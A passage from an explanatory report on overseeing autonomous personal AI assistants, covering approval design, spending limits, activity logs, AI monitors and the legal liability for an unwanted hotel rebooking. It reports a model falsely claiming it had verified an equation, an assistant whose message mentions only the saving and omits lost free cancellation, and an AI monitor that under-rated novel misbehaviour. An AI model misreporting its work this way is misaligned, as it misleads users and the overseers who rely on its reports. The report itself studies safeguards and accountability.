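With grouped review, the assistant could collect minor proposals and show them together in the evening. The parent would face one interruption instead of eight, at a time when she is free to think, and she might spot conflicts between proposals that look fine separately. But an "approve all" button lets one bad item through with seven good ones. The list should put the most consequential items first, leave every item unticked and treat anything she doesn't tick as refused. Grouping doesn't work for a slot that will be gone by the evening. There seems to be little direct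 evidence on whether people check grouped requests from an assistant more carefully than single ones, so for now the case for grouping rests mainly on research about interruptions.

A spending ceiling or a block on permanent deletion holds whatever the user clicks, even if they aren't paying attention. If separate software enforces the limit, it also holds when the model loses an instruction, as OpenClaw did. Training a model to refuse is less dependable. In OpenAI's tests of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, ChatGPT agent refused 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the o3 version of Operator.

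At launch, OpenAI also placed several limits on ChatGPT agent that were outside the model's control. It switched off the agent's memory so that a malicious website couldn't trick it into revealing what was stored there, and it restricted what the agent's command line could fetch from the internet. In sensitive places such as an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

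Watch Mode let the assistant act only under the user's supervision. That can't work for an assistant that runs overnight, since its main appeal is that nobody has to be there. The nearest equivalent would be to let it prepare sensitive steps while the user is away and complete them only once she returns. Every fixed limit will also sometimes block something she wants. For example, a $200 spending limit would stop an assistant from rebooking a cancelled flight at midnight, even though the cheapest seats might be gone by morning. She should be able to raise the limit, but only in advance and in the settings, because a button on the request itself would make the limit just another approval prompt.

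An activity log can't prevent the first mistake, but users can use it to find actions for which the assistant never requested approval. OpenAI now lets users tap a dot's profile to see work in progress, background monitoring and recent results, and to delete tasks they no longer want. Users who see an assistant's actions early can stop it, as the employee with the virtual machines did by objecting while the model was still working.

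The record has to come from the tools, not from the model's account. In another case from the GPT-5.6 card, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. A summary by the same model might have repeated the false claim.

Few people will read a full log every day, so a second AI system could read it for them and flag the worst entries. OpenAI's monitor rated 21 real transcripts of known problems, all of which staff had put at level 3, and it gave that rating or higher in 97.6 per cent of repeated checks. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of a problem from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but it put fewer than half of them at level 3, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4. A personal assistant that alerted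 its user only to the entries rated most serious could therefore fail to report many of the mistakes its developers hadn't anticipated, but including level 2 would give her more messages to ignore.

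## Who answers when an unrequested action goes wrong?

Suppose the parent books a $600 hotel room for the Easter holiday, with free cancellation until the day before she arrives. She has given her assistant a standing permission that reads, "If one of my bookings gets cheaper, switch me to the lower price." In February, the assistant finds the same room for $480. It cancels the old booking, buys the new one with a card she has saved on the hotel's website, and leaves her a message saying it has saved her $120, without mentioning that the new booking is non-refundable. Three weeks later her son breaks his leg, and the family has to stay at home. She could have cancelled the old booking for free, but the hotel keeps the $480 she paid for the new one.

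If an assistant books a hotel room without being asked, the user might have to honour the contract with the hotel and still have a claim against the company that runs the assistant. That company might owe her an explanation even if it owes her no money. So it helps to ask separately whom the contract binds, who bears the loss and who has to explain what happened.

The case goes slightly beyond current products, since OpenAI and Meta both describe assistants that ask before they buy. But the parent could lose the same $480 today if she approved a request that mentioned only the saving. No court seems to have ruled on either version, so the answers depend on how older rules apply.

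### Does the contract bind her?

In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without human review. *Section 14*, the Massachusetts General Court's version of the rule, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The assistant and the hotel's booking system formed a contract this way, so the parent can't escape it just because she was asleep.

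The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters' comments give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock data meet conditions its owner has set, and the order counts as the owner's. The parent's rule about cheaper bookings resembles those conditions, but the drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, and her assistant filled a gap in the rule by treating free cancellation as unimportant. The drafters expected that software might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt. A court could find that the assistant went beyond her permission, but the hotel would reply that it received a normal booking and couldn't have known about any limit.

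Under *Section 10* of the Act (Massachusetts General Court), someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly and return whatever she received, without having benefited from it. A typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page.

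The rule probably doesn't help the parent, because it covers errors by individuals and the software made this one. Hotel websites also usually show the cancellation terms before the final click, which probably counts as a chance to correct the booking even if only the assistant saw them. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually requires showing that the hotel had reason to know of the error or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for forty rooms for one family might have alerted the hotel, but a single discounted room wouldn't.

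Countries that want more specific rules can enact the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the two sides to a contract can agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify them, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The provider controlled much of how the assistant works, but the parent set the rule and stood to save $120, so a court would probably attribute the booking to her.

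An optional rule, Article 8, softens this by stopping the hotel from relying on the booking if the parent could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't. She could perhaps show that she hadn't expected to lose free cancellation, although cheap rates are often non-refundable. But the hotel had no reason to suspect that the booking was not what she expected.

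Lawyers also disagree about what makes an outcome unexpected. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers businesses several definitions to choose from. One compares the action with the limits the user set, and another with what the parties could reasonably expect. The choice would matter to the parent if similar definitions applied to consumers. Her assistant kept to her rule, since the new room was cheaper, so the booking wasn't unexpected under the first definition, but it may have been under the second.

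Model rules drafted by the European Law Institute, an independent organisation, would give consumers more protection, but they have no legal force unless legislators adopt them. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), suppliers of digital assistants would have to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or opt out entirely. Another rule limits how far an assistant's action counts as the consumer's if it departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns at the webinar about fairness to traders. In the booking case, the hotel did nothing wrong and may have turned other guests away. If the contract didn't bind the parent, the hotel could lose $480 because of software it neither chose nor supplied.

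### Can she withdraw from the purchase?

If the parent lives in the European Union, she can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from the day they arrive. Since June 2026, online traders have had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function. The right to withdraw would solve most of the problem if the assistant had bought her a suitcase and she noticed in time.

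But the right doesn't cover hotel rooms, hire cars or leisure events booked for specific dates, because the trader has set aside capacity it may not be able to resell. It doesn't cover most passenger transport either, so it applies to few of the bookings a travel assistant would make. It also excludes some goods, such as made-to-order furniture and food that spoils quickly.

The parent has one more argument under EU law. A trader has to make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually with a button labelled to that effect. Otherwise the contract doesn't bind the consumer. Here software pressed the button, so the parent could argue that she never acknowledged anything. The hotel could answer that she did so through an assistant she had authorised. The directive containing this rule dates from 2011 and doesn't address the situation. The European Law Institute's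 *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision Making* nevertheless concludes that the consumer directives it reviewed need mostly minor adjustments to work with digital assistants.

### Was the payment unauthorised?

Banks often have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but the rules requiring this mainly protect people from thieves. In the United States, a debit card payment or electronic transfer is unauthorised if another person made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. If a customer gives her card to a relative who then spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable, unless she has told the bank that the relative no longer has permission. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under this definition. If a court treated an assistant like the relative, the parent couldn't recover the hotel payment from her bank.

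American credit-card rules limit the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment isn't unauthorised if whoever used the card had even implied or apparent authority, and the parent's standing permission probably gave the assistant at least that.

In the EU, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She usually bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest. These rules would help her if the assistant had ignored a ban on spending, though the bank might argue that she had been careless with her login.

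A fingerprint approval protects her from theft, but it can also make it harder for her to recover money she spent by mistake. Suppose she had approved the $480 payment in ChatGPT Wallet after reading only "Save $120 on your hotel". She would have authorised the payment even though she misunderstood the contract behind it.

### What might the provider owe her?

The model law doesn't affect any claim against the assistant's provider, so the parent would have to find a basis for one in other law. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after their grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told them that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the same website ruled out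 applications after the journey. The airline refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt.

The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one page of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

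If the hotel's own chatbot had wrongly told the assistant that the new rate was refundable, the hotel would be in much the same position as Air Canada. A claim against the assistant's provider is harder because the parent was asleep and didn't rely on any particular statement, whereas Moffatt read a specific answer and bought tickets because of it. The parent would have a better case if she had approved the switch after reading that the new booking had "the same terms". The ruling also has limited weight elsewhere because, as Business Law Today notes, it comes from a tribunal and not a court.

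The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. It compares this to responsibility for an employee and applies it even when another company designed the agent. It warns of fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

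The guidance addresses firms, such as the hotel, that use agents to deal with customers. It is less clear what a provider owes when its agent acts for the customer. *Custobots and consumer law*, a June 2026 analysis by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the authority's research raises concerns about cancellation rights and mandatory disclosures. In the booking case, for example, the hotel may have displayed its terms properly, but only the assistant read them, and it didn't pass them on.

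The provider would probably point to its terms of use. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024, for customers outside Europe, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, half of what the parent lost. Newer terms may differ, and consumer law in many countries overrides unfair limits.

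EU rules on digital services require an assistant to work as the provider promised and as consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the customer can demand a fix and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract. But a partial refund of the subscription wouldn't cover the room, and national law determines whether she can claim the rest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers:

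- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the parent couldn't use it to recover her $480. It also doesn't compensate people for a breach of privacy or for discrimination as such. She could have a claim if a defective assistant deleted her family photographs or ordered a meal that set off an allergy it had on record. For the most likely mistakes, such as a bad booking or a late fee, she would have to rely on other laws.

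The starting date could also cause disputes. OpenAI expanded the availability of dots in Europe in December 2026, and companies update such assistants often. The new rules can cover an older product after a substantial modification, but it may be hard to tell which update was substantial.

More EU legislation may follow. The European Commission was expected to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a February 2026 report by the think tank CERRE. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it became law.

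### Does she deserve the blame?

Under the current rules, the parent would probably have to accept the booking and would struggle to recover her money. The law doesn't settle the moral question of whether she deserves this.

One argument against her is that she delegated the job. She wrote the rule, nobody forced her to, and she would have kept the $120 if her son hadn't broken his leg. People who have someone else act for them generally can't accept the good results and disown the bad ones. She could also have added "but only if I can still cancel" to the rule.

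But the comparison with a human delegate also helps her. A travel agent who switched her to a non-refundable room without telling her would have done the job badly, and she could complain to the agent or the agency. She would still be responsible to the hotel, but the agent would be responsible to her. Software can't take on that responsibility, so unless its provider does, she has the duties of someone who employs an agent without the usual protection.

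The argument from delegation is also weak when the permission is vague. She agreed to let the assistant find lower prices, and it is a stretch to conclude that she agreed to give up anything it could trade for them. The argument is weaker still if the permission came from a default setting she never changed.

If blame depends on control, the provider is to blame. The provider decided that a price drop would trigger an action, that the assistant could act at night, and that a saving mattered more than free cancellation unless the user objected. It also chose what the message would contain. The parent could influence only one sentence. The provider can also prevent the same mistake for every user by adding one check on refund terms, which no user can do.

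But the provider didn't know that her son would break his leg, and it may not have known how likely she was to cancel. This matters because the switch could have been a good bet. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she will have to cancel, then switching saves $120 in 95 cases out of 100 and loses $480 in the other five:

0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 480 = $90

On average she gains $90, and switching is worthwhile as long as her chance of cancelling is below 20 per cent. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the assistant made a bad decision. For a parent with young children and a sick relative, the chance might well be above 20 per cent. She knows how likely she is to cancel better than the provider does, but she can only use that knowledge if the assistant tells her that the decision depends on it.

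If a provider had to pay for every unlucky switch, it might also stop offering switches, or users might write careless permissions because someone else would pay. So the provider is responsible for predictable failures, such as ignoring refund terms, because it controls the design, but it is not responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a further danger, which is that a person can be blamed for a failure in an automated system she barely controlled. Her taking the blame protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in a confusing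 situation. They made serious errors, but years of automated flying had given them little practice in handling such an emergency.

An approval button can turn a user into a crumple zone. If the parent had tapped "approve" on a request that showed only the saving and not the refund terms, the provider could cite her tap as proof that the decision was hers, even though she would have had only a few seconds to make it. She would be in a weaker position than the pilots, who had training and accepted supervision as part of their job. If she approved dozens of requests a week, habituation would make her even less likely to read each one carefully.

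Elish's idea explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but it doesn't prove that this happened in a given case. Sometimes the person nearest to the mistake is at fault. If the request had included the clear warning "You will lose free cancellation" and the parent had approved it anyway, calling her a crumple zone would only excuse her mistake.

It seems fairest to ask who could have prevented the loss with what they knew at the time. The table applies this test to five versions of the case. Its answers are moral judgements and don't describe the law.

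| What happened | Who should bear most of the loss |
|---|---|
| Her rule allowed non-refundable rates | The parent |
| Her rule mentioned only the price, and the assistant switched overnight | The provider |
| She approved a request that showed only the saving | The provider |
| She approved a request that clearly stated she would lose free cancellation | The parent |
| The hotel's website wrongly described the new rate as refundable | The hotel |

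Someone can also pay for a loss without deserving blame for it. If each customer had a 5 per cent chance of cancelling, a provider that charged $24 per switch could refund everyone who cancelled, and the other customers would still save $96. This would compensate the parent without arguing about whose fault it was. But customers with this guarantee might cancel more often, so the provider would probably need to charge more or exclude some reasons for cancelling.

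### What would a record have to show?

Telling these versions apart requires evidence of what the assistant did and what the parent saw. A record that could settle the dispute needs at least six items.

| Item | In the booking case | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At 02:10 the price fell from $600 to $480 | Why the assistant acted, and why then |
| Evidence used | The hotel's page as the assistant saw it, including the refund terms | Whether the hotel misdescribed the room or the assistant overlooked something |
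| Permission relied on | The exact words of her rule, with the date she wrote it | Whether the switch was within her permission |
| Action | The cancellation and the purchase, each with its time and confirmation number | What happened, and in which order |
| Notice given | The full message, when it went out and whether she opened it | What she knew, and when |
| Chance to undo | "None after purchase", or a deadline and a way to cancel | Whether she could have limited the loss |

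The record has to include the permission as it stood at that moment, because she may have changed her rule afterwards. If the assistant inferred the permission from her past behaviour, the record should show this and list the choices the assistant relied on. If she approved a request, the record needs to include the exact screen she saw, because "user approved" wouldn't show whether the screen mentioned the refund terms.

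The order of events can also matter. If the assistant cancelled the old room before it read the terms of the new one, it took a risk that the parent had no reason to accept. A summary such as "Hotel rebooked, $120 saved" would omit the order.

The logs companies describe cover only part of the list. A dot's activity view could show the parent that the dot was watching hotel prices and had rebooked her room. But in its December announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention a record of the permission behind each action, the evidence the dot used or the time left to undo the action. It also doesn't say whether the record of past actions is kept when a user deletes a task.

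Muse's record lists past and planned actions, so it covers what Muse did and may give some notice beforehand. But Meta doesn't specify whether the record includes the permission or web page that Muse relied on, so even a complete list of actions may not explain why Muse took them. Both companies may record more than they show to users.

It also matters who holds the record. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer helped Moffatt win. The airline's contract defence failed because it didn't supply the terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. But a user can't take a screenshot of what her assistant does while she is asleep, so she needs a copy of the record that she can download.

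Her right to see such a record depends on where she lives. In the EU, she can ask the provider for the personal data it holds about her, and it normally has a month to respond. People can also demand an explanation of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. But those rules mainly concern decisions companies make about people, such as refusing a loan, and it is unclear whether they cover decisions an assistant makes on someone's behalf. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses, but the directive doesn't cover a claim for a lost hotel payment.

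The European Law Institute's principles for automated decisions would go further. They include traceable decisions, stated reasons, human review of significant decisions and a rule that allocates risks to the operator (Rodriguez de las Heras, 2025). The parent could then ask why the assistant had ignored the refund terms, and the provider would need more than a list of completed tasks to answer her.

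Keeping such records creates a privacy risk, because the evidence for one hotel booking could include her son's school holidays, her card details and emails from relatives. The provider could reduce the risk by storing only the lines that the assistant relied on, encrypting them and deleting them after a fixed time. But a customer in the EU can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so deleting the log after 30 days could be too soon.
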